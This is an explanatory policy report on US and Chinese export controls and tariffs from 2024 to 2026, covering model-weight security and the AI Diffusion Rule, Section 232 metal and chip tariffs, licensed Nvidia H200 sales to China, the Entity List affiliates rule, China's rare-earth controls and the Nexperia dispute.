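In 2024 the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal model weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building, and described five levels of security. It concluded that no developer could yet withstand a determined operation by the most capable states, and that doing so would take years and help from government security agencies. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the machines that held its weights, but it did not claim to be safe from the most sophisticated state attackers.

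A thief who controls a server might hide pieces of the weights in a model's ordinary answers, which pass through the API and look harmless. In 2025 Roy Rinberg, Adam Karvonen and colleagues tested a defence in which a second, trusted computer checks whether the model would have produced each answer. On a model with 30 billion weights, the method slowed the theft by a factor of more than 200, so a theft that would have taken six months would take a century. The method doesn't help against somebody who copies the files directly, so a developer still needs the limits on outgoing data and the vetting of staff.

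### From non-enforcement to removal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the administration's complaint that the rule had "stifled American innovation". The administration promised a replacement but gave no date.

The announcement dealt mainly with chips. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* points out that BIS did not specifically address the control on weights, which stayed in the regulations. The control was still there after GAO, the congressional auditor, ruled on the non-enforcement policy. The law firm Pillsbury then told clients that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, even though the government had publicly disowned it, and advised exporters of covered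 weights to keep checking their transactions against it.

Meanwhile, the administration replaced the caps with separate deals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there licence-free access to advanced chips from 10 July 2026. The Diffusion Rule had placed the country in the middle group, but it now had terms closer to those of the top group because it had negotiated them directly with the US government.

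The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights, and most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, as part of its rule on rented computing. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the Diffusion Rule was never enforced, so nobody can say from experience whether the control on weights would have worked. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide scope of the direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception for companies that make or store those chips.

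No entry on the control list now names model weights, but unpublished weights sent from the United States are probably still subject to the EAR as ordinary technology or software. If so, an American developer would need a licence to send them to Huawei or another company on the Entity List, to an embargoed country such as Iran, or to anyone it knew would use them to build weapons of mass destruction. It could generally send them without a licence to an unlisted Chinese company with no such plans.

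Two other measures cover the chips used to produce the weights. Under guidance from May 2025, an exporter may need a licence for chips if it knows they will be used to train a model for such weapons or for military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that sellers of H200 chips to China must meet conditions on remote users, including limits on transfers of weights.

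Thieves can also be prosecuted under hacking and trade secret laws. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. While working with Chinese companies, he had copied files about Google's AI chips and data centres for about a year before Google found out.

Two newer laws cover the security of model weights at home, which the Diffusion Rule had left out. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as in the Diffusion Rule, to publish how they secure unreleased weights. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is in that class. Neither law requires a licence to send the weights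 abroad.

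## Tariffs on metal goods and chips, 2025–2026

As the Trump administration abandoned worldwide limits on chip exports, it used Section 232 far more widely than before. It extended the metal tariffs to hundreds more products in August 2025, and in January 2026 it imposed the first Section 232 duty on AI chips.

### How companies got products added

In February 2025 President Trump raised the aluminium tariff to 25 percent, the same as steel, and ended all country exemptions and the system of product exclusions. In June he doubled both tariffs to 50 percent, except for British metal. His February orders also told the Commerce Department to set up an "inclusions process", through which American companies could ask it to tax more products.

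Any American producer of steel or aluminium goods, or an association of such producers, could apply. The request had to show that rising imports of a product threatened national security or undermined the existing tariffs. *Section 232 Inclusions Processes*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes three two-week windows a year for requests and a public docket of those requests. Other companies then had 14 days to comment. BIS was supposed to decide within 60 days of receiving a request.

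Companies filed the first requests in May 2025, and the additions took effect on 18 August. The law firm Steptoe (2025) counted 407 new codes and found that BIS had apparently approved nearly every request, except where another trade action or investigation already covered the product. The new list included bulldozers, refrigerators, wind turbine blades and kitchen knives. It also included paint, pesticides, propane and some dairy products, which contain no steel or aluminium but come in metal containers. None of those would have met the 2020 definition of a derivative, which required metal to make up two thirds of the cost of a product's materials.

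Such a high approval rate suggests that BIS did little to separate security needs from ordinary requests for protection. Manufacturers who use metal had a weaker position, because they could comment on a request but, with the exclusions gone, could not ask for relief afterwards. A request from an American motor maker might therefore raise the price that a pump maker in Ohio paid for imported motors. The August additions also covered goods already at sea, so importers owed duty on orders they had priced without it.

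Tractor maker Deere expected tariffs of all kinds to cost it about $600 million in its 2025 financial year, and named the steel and aluminium tariffs among the causes. The Congressional Research Service reports that some business groups say the 2025 expansion harms American manufacturers, while some metal producers say the tariffs are critical to raising output.

The security argument for taxing finished goods is stronger than the list of dairy products suggests. China ships little steel directly to the United States, so a tariff on the metal alone falls mainly on allies such as Canada. But China supplies 16 percent of the finished goods now under the steel tariffs, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*. Mexico supplies even more, so the extension also falls heavily on a close trading partner.

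### Pricing the metal inside a product

For most derivative goods, the 2025 duty applied only to the value of the steel or aluminium they contained. This suited a policy meant to protect metal producers, but the duty was hard to calculate because few importers knew that value.

American customs officials told importers to use the invoice paid by the buyer of the metal. Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The New Rules*, a law firm's guide, explains that the importer often could not get that invoice. Even the foreign manufacturer might not know how much it had paid for the metal in a given product, because it bought steel from several suppliers and kept it in stock.

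A German packaging machine might have steel brackets from a local workshop that bought steel sheet from a dealer, scrapped some of it, and charged the machine's maker for cutting and welding the rest. The value of the steel could be the price of the sheet or the much higher price of the finished brackets, and an importer in Chicago probably has neither invoice.

Importers resorted to supplier invoices, cost accounts and their own estimates. They also had a reason to keep the declared steel value low, because every dollar they moved from the steel portion to the rest of the machine saved 50 cents in metal duty, although the rest was still subject to the general tariff on goods from the machine's country of origin.

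### Duty on the whole product

On 2 April 2026 Trump replaced this system. From 6 April the duty applied to a product's full value, and its tariff code determined the rate:

| Type of product | Duty on full value, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Steel, aluminium and copper, and goods made almost entirely of them | 50% |
| Many goods in which metal is one component among others | 25% |
| Certain industrial and electrical grid equipment, until the end of 2027 | Enough to bring the total with the ordinary duty to 15% |
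| Goods made abroad from American metal | 10% |
| Listed goods with less than 15% metal by weight | None |

British goods made from British steel or aluminium face a tariff of 25 percent where the usual rate is 50 percent, and 15 percent where it is 25 percent. Importers pay the tariff only once on a product that contains several of the metals. The weight exemption does not apply to goods in the tariff schedule's chapters for steel, copper and aluminium. Trump removed some products from the list, but goods made from American metal, which were exempt in 2025, now face a 10 percent tariff.

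Suppose an American company imports a $1,000 machine containing $200 worth of steel. In late 2025 it owed 50 percent of $200, or $100. Under the new system it owes $250 if the machine is in the 25 percent group, and no Section 232 duty if metal makes up less than 15 percent of the machine's weight. Here are the results for different amounts of steel, assuming that the ordinary duty is zero:

| Steel in a $1,000 machine | Late 2025 | 2026, 25% group | 2026, 15% group |
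|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50 | $250 | $150 |
| $200 | $100 | $250 | $150 |
| $500 | $250 | $250 | $150 |
| $800 | $400 | $250 | $150 |

At the 25 percent rate, importers pay more under the new system whenever steel makes up less than half of a machine's value. The change therefore hurt importers of sophisticated machines most, because steel is a small part of those machines' value.

The table overstates the increase because it leaves out other tariffs. In late 2025 the importer also owed the general tariff for the machine's country of origin on the $800 that was not steel. If that rate was 15 percent, it added $120, for a total of $220. The Supreme Court struck down those country tariffs in February 2026. A temporary 10 percent tariff on most imports replaced them, but it did not apply to goods under Section 232, so the total for this machine rose from $220 to $250. If the machine had been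 exempt from the metal duty because of its weight, the importer would have owed $100 under the temporary tariff.

In November 2026 the White House proposed tariffs of 15 to 35 percent on China, the European Union, Taiwan and 11 other countries, according to Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026). If these tariffs also exempt goods subject to Section 232 duties, an importer facing the 35 percent rate would instead prefer to owe the 25 percent metal duty.

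The weight exemption helps fewer machines than one might expect, because steel is heavy and cheap. At a dollar a kilogram, $200 buys 200 kilograms of steel, and a machine containing that much would have to weigh more than 1.3 tonnes to be less than 15 percent steel by weight. If the $200 bought precisely machined parts instead, the machine would contain less metal and qualify more easily. The exemption mostly benefits products such as electronics, or paint and food that came under the tariff because of their tins.

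Importers no longer have to value the metal, but a different tariff code can now halve or double the duty on the whole product. Foley expects customs officials to examine codes and the evidence for weight and origin much more closely. Manufacturers whose products are just above the 15 percent threshold also have a reason to replace a steel panel with plastic or make the plastic parts heavier.

### From request windows to rolling additions

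The April proclamation ended the inclusions process after only two rounds of requests. The Commerce Secretary and the US Trade Representative can now add products at any time. They may ask for public comments but do not have to, as Thompson Hine explains. American producers lost their right to a decision within 60 days, and without fixed request windows, importers no longer know when to watch for new requests.

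In June 2026 Trump lowered the duty on more products until the end of 2027. The duty on bulldozers, forklifts and similar equipment from the EU, Japan, South Korea and several other partners is now at most 15 percent, unless their ordinary duty is already higher. Products now need only 85 percent American metal, down from 95 percent, to qualify for the 10 percent rate. Trump also added steel racks and the aluminium plates used in printing.

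For Canadian and Mexican equipment that meets the terms of the North American trade agreement, the 25 percent duty does not apply to American content, up to 40 percent of the product's value. The duty on a $10,000 Mexican forklift with $4,000 of American parts is therefore 25 percent of $6,000, or $1,500. That is 15 percent of the forklift's full value, the minimum allowed, so using more American parts would not lower the duty.

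Commerce proposed extending the Section 232 tariffs to 14 more categories of derivative products in August 2026 and took comments until the 27th. SteelOrbis' *US proposes expanding Section 232 tariffs to 14 additional derivative product categories* (2026) lists trailers, fire extinguishers, floor safes, welding machine parts and brass musical instruments among them. Commerce said these products were mostly metal by weight and that importing them could undermine the existing tariffs. This is a stricter test than in 2025, when a metal container could be enough for a product to be covered. Under Commerce's reasoning, a product does not need military importance of its own, because the claim is that imports such as trumpets displace American metal.

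The proposal also brings back some of the valuation problem. Importers of steel containers filled with propane or oxygen would owe a 50 percent tariff on the value of the container alone, so they would again have to separate the price of the steel from the price of the contents.

Imports of steel itself fell by 21 percent in 2025, to $25 billion, and aluminium imports fell by 5 percent, to $18 billion. American steel output reached an 18-year high in late October 2026, according to the industry's own figures. Mills have gained business under the tariffs, but these figures do not show how much of the gain came from taxing finished goods. Companies that use steel also paid high prices for it in 2026.

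### A tariff on two AI chips

Trump had promised a tariff of about 100 percent on foreign chips, exempting companies that made chips in the United States. By November 2025 officials were privately saying that the tariff might not come soon, partly because they wanted to avoid a trade clash with China, according to Reuters' *Trump's semiconductor tariff plan likely delayed, officials say* (2025).

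The Commerce Secretary reported in December 2025 that chip imports threatened national security. The United States used about a quarter of the world's chips but fully made only about 10 percent of what it needed. Although the finding was broad, the proclamation of 14 January 2026 imposed a 25 percent duty on only a few chips and products containing them (Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, 2026).

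A chip owes the duty if both its TPP and its memory bandwidth fall within one of two narrow bands. Pillsbury gives the limits. Nvidia's H200 fits the first band and AMD's MI325X, a rival AI chip, fits the second:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| First band | 14,000–17,500 | 4,500–5,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| Second band | 20,800–21,100 | 5,800–6,200 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 |

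The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but slower memory, so the tariff doesn't cover it. Nor does it cover Nvidia's newer and more expensive Blackwell chips, which are too fast for either band. A tariff meant to move chipmaking to the United States would be unlikely to leave out the most valuable chips. These limits make sense only because they cover the H200 and MI325X, the chips that Trump had just agreed to let Chinese companies buy.

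Covered chips are exempt from the duty if they are imported for American data centres, repairs, research, startups, public bodies, or consumer or industrial products outside data centres. The Commerce Secretary can exempt other uses. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the chips still subject to the duty as those not intended for use in the United States. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with no meaningful duty paid.

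### Plans to tax servers and laptops

The January proclamation described the duty as the first of two phases. The government would negotiate with chip-producing countries, and Trump might then impose broad tariffs on chips, chipmaking equipment and products made with them. Companies that invested in American chipmaking would pay less.

An agreement with Taiwan that month showed how such a discount might work. While building a chip factory in the United States, a Taiwanese company could import 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties on chips. After finishing the factory, it could import 1.5 times the new capacity duty-free.

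The Commerce Department was supposed to review the market for data-centre chips by 1 July, so that Trump could decide whether to change the duty. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department had not published the review by 27 August. That week, news reports described a plan for phased tariffs that could cover laptops, game consoles and servers. *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* (Tom's Hardware) adds that the data-centre exemption might end. Officials had not settled the rates or how much a company would have to invest to qualify for relief. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that committed to American manufacturing (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

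Ending the exemption could be very expensive. A 25 percent duty on all $143.2 billion of those imports would have come to $35.8 billion in half a year, though many of them might fall outside the narrow bands. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, estimated that applying the 25 percent rate to data centres would cost the economy $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. That estimate warrants some caution because the association's members would pay much of the duty.

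A tariff on finished electronics would also have the problem that made the 2025 metal system fail. Most chips enter the United States inside other products, and a laptop contains dozens from different makers. If only the chips were taxed, the importer would have to find out what each one cost. In late 2025 the White House considered basing the tax on the number of chips in a device, according to RegFollower. That would be easier to check, but a processor worth hundreds of dollars would count the same as a power chip worth a few cents. Taxing the device's full value would be easier still. At 25 percent, the tariff on a $1,000 laptop with $200 worth of chips would be $250, the same as on the machine with $200 of steel.

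No broader chip tariff appears to have taken effect by 5 December 2026, so the narrow January duty and its exemptions remained. The threat of a broader tariff may already have had some effect on investment. On 4 December, TSMC announced another $100 billion for its Arizona site, which could bring the total to $365 billion (Stimson, 2026, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*). But TSMC has been expanding in Arizona since 2020, and strong demand for AI chips gives it good reason to build more factories.

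### The price of selling to China

The January duty also gave the government a way to collect money from chip sales to China. The government had first asked for a share of those sales in August 2025, when it agreed to license Nvidia's H20, which it had blocked in April, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. AMD accepted the same terms for its comparable chip. The government published no regulation requiring the payment, and Nvidia sold few H20s under the deal because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them.

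In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the far more powerful H200 to China, this time in exchange for 25 percent of the sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told lawmakers that Trump had initially asked for 50 percent, Huang had offered 15 percent, and they had settled on 25 percent (Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

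The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the licensing terms on 15 January 2026. It would review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided that they were already on sale in the United States. The exporter also has to meet several other conditions:

- American customers must not have to wait longer for their own advanced chips, and production for China must not take up factory capacity needed for American orders.
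- Exports of the chip to China and Macau must not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- An independent laboratory must test samples from every shipment inside the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must secure the chips, check its own customers and keep military users out. The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places, such as Russia and Iran.

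The laboratory confirms that the chips are no faster than the exporter claimed. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It can test a sample it chooses itself instead of testing every chip.

BIS measures the 50 percent limit by shipments in its explanation but by TPP in the binding text. The two methods give the same answer if every chip in an application is an H200. They could differ if BIS allowed an exporter to count versions with different speeds together.

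The limit applies separately to each product and counts all its American sales since launch. Nvidia may send up to 50,000 H200s to China for every 100,000 it has shipped to American customers. Those 50,000 chips have about as much computing power as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country in its middle group, such as India, over three years. But the limit will now rise slowly, because American buyers have mostly moved on to newer chips.

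The supply condition may be harder to meet. John Molenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, warned in January 2026 that a worldwide memory shortage could make it difficult to satisfy. Each H200 needs 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which chips for American customers also use.

A Chinese cloud company can apply under the new policy for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but if it wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS still applies a presumption of denial. This seems backwards, because American officials might find the Malaysian data centre easier to inspect.

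### Why an export pays an import duty

TSMC makes the H200's processor in Taiwan, but the January licence policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will deny shipments directly from Taiwan to China. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States first, and chips that are only passing through on their way to China do not qualify for any of the exemptions in the tariff proclamation.

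Even without the testing requirement, the chips would be exposed to the duty, because they would have to enter the country to qualify for the more lenient review. But the requirement closes a possible way around the duty. American law treats areas called foreign trade zones as outside the customs territory for tariff purposes, so a company can normally bring goods into a zone and export them again without paying tariffs. The licence rule requires the laboratory to test the chips in "the customs territory of the United States", which seems to exclude a zone.

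Importers can usually claim a refund of most of the duty when they export the goods, but the proclamation forbids this. Pillsbury suggests that companies might still use a temporary import bond, which lets them bring in goods for testing without paying duty if they export them by a deadline. Nvidia does not seem to have had that option. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reports that the company's first H200 licence, in February 2026, required inspection in the United States and a 25 percent duty.

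This indirect arrangement has a legal advantage. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control act forbids charging a fee for a licence application. A direct payment of 25 percent in return for a licence could violate both. An import duty is formally neither an export tax nor a licence fee, although an exporter could still argue that it is in effect an export tax. The duty is also a strange use of Section 232, since it falls almost entirely on chips that will leave the country.

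The duty may bring in less than a quarter of the sale price, because customs applies it to the chip's value at import. If Nvidia imports a chip valued at $20,000, pays $5,000 in duty and charges the Chinese buyer $25,000, the government receives 20 percent of what the buyer pays.

### Whether to sell at all

Huang's main argument for selling AI chips to China is that a ban gives Huawei a protected home market. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he defends licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence. If Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, they will find it harder to switch to Chinese ones. Nvidia can also spend its Chinese revenue on research. Huang has said China's AI chip market could be worth about $50 billion in the coming years.

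Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the United States should not sell China any powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. China cannot yet make enough advanced chips to meet its own demand, so in the short run an imported H200 probably adds to its computing power instead of replacing a Huawei chip. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of increasing the company's profits at the expense of national security and asked why the government had let him do so (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

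The revenue share raises a separate objection. When the government took 15 percent of the H20 sales, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that "chip export controls aren't bargaining chips". A payment does not make a dangerous chip any safer to sell to China, and a duty on a chip that is safe to sell raises its price, which helps Huawei and weakens the case for selling the chip. The arrangement also makes it harder for Washington to persuade the Netherlands that security requires ASML to give up sales in China.

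The practical argument for sending the chips through the United States is that each shipment leaves a record officials can check, as Tom's Hardware notes, and the laboratory can detect a chip that is faster than labeled. These checks don't help much once the chips are in China, where BIS depends on what the buyer tells the exporter about who uses them.

Few H200s had reached China by mid-2026. By May, Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy them, but Beijing's security concerns held up shipments, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

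Those delays weaken Huang's argument more than Amodei's. China was protecting its chipmakers from Nvidia even when Washington allowed the sales, so an American licence alone cannot keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Beijing can also let in H200s when its own companies need them most and block them once Huawei can supply enough.

Some members of Congress want more say over the licences. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require the administration to send Congress a certification 30 days before licensing exports of advanced chips to China or another country of concern.

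## Ownership and trace content: the US affiliates rule and China's rare-earth rule, 2025–2026

Until September 2025, an American supplier could lawfully sell goods to a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List even if it couldn't sell them to the company itself. A listing covered the company's branches in the same country, which are legally part of it, but not a separate subsidiary unless BIS listed that too. On 29 September BIS extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later China announced a rule under which some foreign goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. By mid-November both governments had suspended their rules as part of a trade truce.

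### Adding up the owners

The affiliates rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published as *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), describes the evasion it was meant to stop. A listed company could set up a new foreign company, and exporters might not realise who owned it. BIS had to publish a further rule to list that company, and meanwhile its owner could set up another.

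BIS took the 50 percent threshold from the Treasury, which has long used it for financial sanctions. BIS adds together the stakes of all listed owners. If Companies A and B are both on the Entity List, and A owns 35 percent of Company C while B owns 15 percent, C is restricted because their stakes add up to 50 percent. C is subject to the stricter of the two owners' listing terms, regardless of which owner has the larger stake.

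The restrictions also pass down a chain of companies. If C owns half of Company D, D is restricted too, even though A and B's combined share of D is only 25 percent. But if A were the only listed owner and held 49 percent of C, neither C nor D would be covered, even if C owned all of D.

A listed owner could therefore avoid the rule by selling a small stake to a friendly buyer. BIS tried to prevent this by treating a significant minority stake, or shared directors, as a red flag that the exporter has to investigate. But a new company that belongs on paper to an employee's cousin has no listed owner, so the ownership test does not cover it.

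The rule also extended the foreign direct product rules to affiliates. In one of BIS's examples, a company under the Huawei rules owns 15 percent of a firm, and a company under the rule for Russia's military buyers owns 35 percent. Foreign-made goods that fall under either rule then need a licence before they can be sent to that firm.

### The burden on exporters

Before the affiliates rule, a seller could look up a buyer's name in the US government's combined screening list. Under the new rule, a buyer could be restricted without appearing there, so sellers had to find out who owned their customers. They were liable even for an honest mistake. If a seller knew that a listed company owned part of a customer but not how much, it had to find out, find an exception or apply for a licence. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* calls these "eye-popping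 obligations".

When BIS suspended the rule, it estimated that the suspension would reduce licence applications by only 245 over the year. That figure excludes most of the work, which is checking buyers who turn out not to need a licence. BIS argued that exporters should already be checking ownership because of the Treasury's sanctions. This is reasonable for a large company with a compliance department, but harder on a small distributor whose customer is privately held and publishes nothing about its shareholders.

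An affiliate that posed little risk could ask for an exclusion. The committee that decides such requests includes the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments and must be unanimous to change an entry.

### China's 0.1 percent test

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are used to make the strong magnets in electric motors and missiles. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, China has required export licences for seven of the 17.

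On 9 October 2025, China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* extended these controls to goods made abroad. It listed certain magnets, parts and modules containing those magnets, and sputtering targets (the blocks of material from which chip factories deposit thin films on wafers), rather than covering everything that contains a rare earth. A foreign maker would need a Chinese permit to export one of these items anywhere except China if listed Chinese metals, alloys or oxides made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value.

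For example, a German motor that sells for $50 and contains 6 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium has a Chinese share of 0.12 percent, so its maker would need Beijing's permission to ship it to France. A $5,000 pump containing the same motor and no other Chinese rare earths would have a share of 0.0012 percent, so it would not be covered. The test therefore mainly affected components. The motor's maker would also have to find out what the dysprosium cost, much as American importers had to value the steel in their machines.

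Several clauses of the notice closely resemble American rules:

| | China's Notice 61 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic goods resold from abroad | Permit for listed rare-earth items | EAR covers US-origin goods anywhere |
| Domestic content in foreign goods | 0.1% of value | Usually 25%; 10% for a few destinations; zero for some goods |
| Foreign goods made with domestic technology | Listed metals, magnets and targets | Foreign direct product rules |
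| Subsidiaries of listed buyers | Refusal in principle if the parent controls at least 50% | Affiliates rule, which adds up all listed owners |
| Advanced chips and AI | Case-by-case review for logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory with 256 or more layers, and AI with potential military uses | Licences for AI chips and for equipment going to advanced Chinese factories |
| Exempt countries | None | More than 30 for many chipmaking machines |
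| Paperwork for the next buyer | Compulsory declaration | Optional certificate |

*China's new restriction on rare earths*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, traces the design of China's rule to the American direct product rule and the section of the EAR that defines which items it covers. The Chinese ministry defended controls on rare earths as common international practice, according to SMM's *The scope of rare earth items subject to this round of controls*. This defence has some merit, because Washington had long claimed similar powers over foreign goods. However, Washington exempted many allied sellers, while China exempted no country.

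Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translates the technology clause as covering only foreign goods that use Chinese rare earths. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More* reads it as covering goods made with Chinese technology, which could include a magnet made in Estonia from Australian ore. The law firm's reading is more likely, because the content test would already cover most magnets made from Chinese rare earths.

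Another Chinese announcement that day restricted rare-earth technology. Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths* reports that the announcement counted training, joint research and consultancy as exports, and barred Chinese citizens from giving substantive help to certain rare-earth operations abroad. In October 2022, the United States had similarly restricted Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories.

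Like the American content rules, the notice gave foreign manufacturers a reason to look for other suppliers. But to get below 0.1 percent, a company would have to replace almost all its Chinese material, and few could do that quickly while China does most of the world's refining. Nobody knows how well China could have enforced the rule, because it suspended the notice on 7 November, before the content and technology clauses were due to start on 1 December. Only the clause on Chinese-origin goods had taken effect.

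### Nexperia

The affiliates rule also covered companies in allied countries, such as Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers and that often cost a few cents each. BIS put Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024, but Nexperia itself remained free to buy American goods until the affiliates rule took effect on 29 September 2025.

The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give itself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's main decisions. In early October an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, the founder of Wingtech, and placed Wingtech's shares under independent management. China responded on 4 October by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations.

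Nexperia made many of its wafers in Europe but sent them to China to be cut into chips and packaged. The head of its Chinese business told Yicai Global that about 70 percent of the company's shipments came from its plant in Dongguan (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). Within weeks carmakers were running short of chips. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. In late October Nexperia's Dutch managers also stopped sending wafers to Dongguan.

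The affiliates rule was only part of the cause of the Dutch intervention, and it probably affected the timing more than the grounds. Dutch court papers show that American officials warned the Netherlands in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to qualify for an exemption. The coming rule therefore gave Nexperia's other managers and the Dutch government a reason to separate the company from Wingtech. But the government denied acting under American pressure, and said it feared that Nexperia's technology and production would move to China. The court was also concerned about a conflict of interest, because the chief executive had ordered more wafers than Nexperia needed from another company he controlled.

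China began exempting some Nexperia exports in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. By then BIS had suspended the affiliates rule, but Nexperia remained divided. Zhang (2026), in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, a report in the state-run China Daily, says the Chinese business began mass production on larger wafers less than 11 months after losing its wafer supply.

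In November 2026 Nexperia sought $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, accusing them of building a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejected the claim. On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in Chinese lawsuits, with penalties of up to €300 million, but Wingtech says the order has no effect in China (Global Times, 2026, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*). The court-appointed officials running Nexperia are now looking for investors. They deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says they proposed doing so (Evertiq, 2026, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*).

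### The truce and its extension

Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed to suspend several trade measures for a year. China suspended Notice 61 on 7 November (ChemRadar, *Announcement No. 61 of 2025 of the Ministry of Commerce*, 2025), and the United States suspended the affiliates rule on 10 November. Under the US notice (Federal Register, 2025), the rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension.

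Neither rule returned on schedule. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its suspension of the affiliates rule until 10 January 2027, without changing the rule. China also extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls until January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China also extended by two months its suspension of a ban on supplying certain American companies with goods that have military uses. The suspensions never covered China's licence requirement for the first seven rare earths, which is still in force.

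Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on rare earths or technology. As of 5 December 2026, both rules were therefore due to return in January unless the governments extended the suspensions or reached a deal.

BIS wrote in September 2025 that national security required the affiliates rule or a stricter one, yet it suspended the rule six weeks later. Avoiding China's rare-earth controls may have mattered more to American security than closing the subsidiary gap, at least for a year. But the bargain shows other countries that they can get an American export control suspended by threatening a scarce supply. It also gave listed companies more than a year to reduce their stakes in subsidiaries below 50 percent before the rule returned.

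### Chinese-owned buyers of AI chips

The truce did not affect a separate ownership test for AI chips, which applies to Chinese companies whether or not they are on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, said exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a company anywhere outside the United States if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another D:5 country or Macau. In June, a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) FAQ confirmed that the requirement covers servers containing the chips.

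BIS introduced the requirement in November 2023. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering upper-tier chips into a new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later, BIS said it would not enforce the new requirement, but it did not say whether it would still enforce the older one for Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

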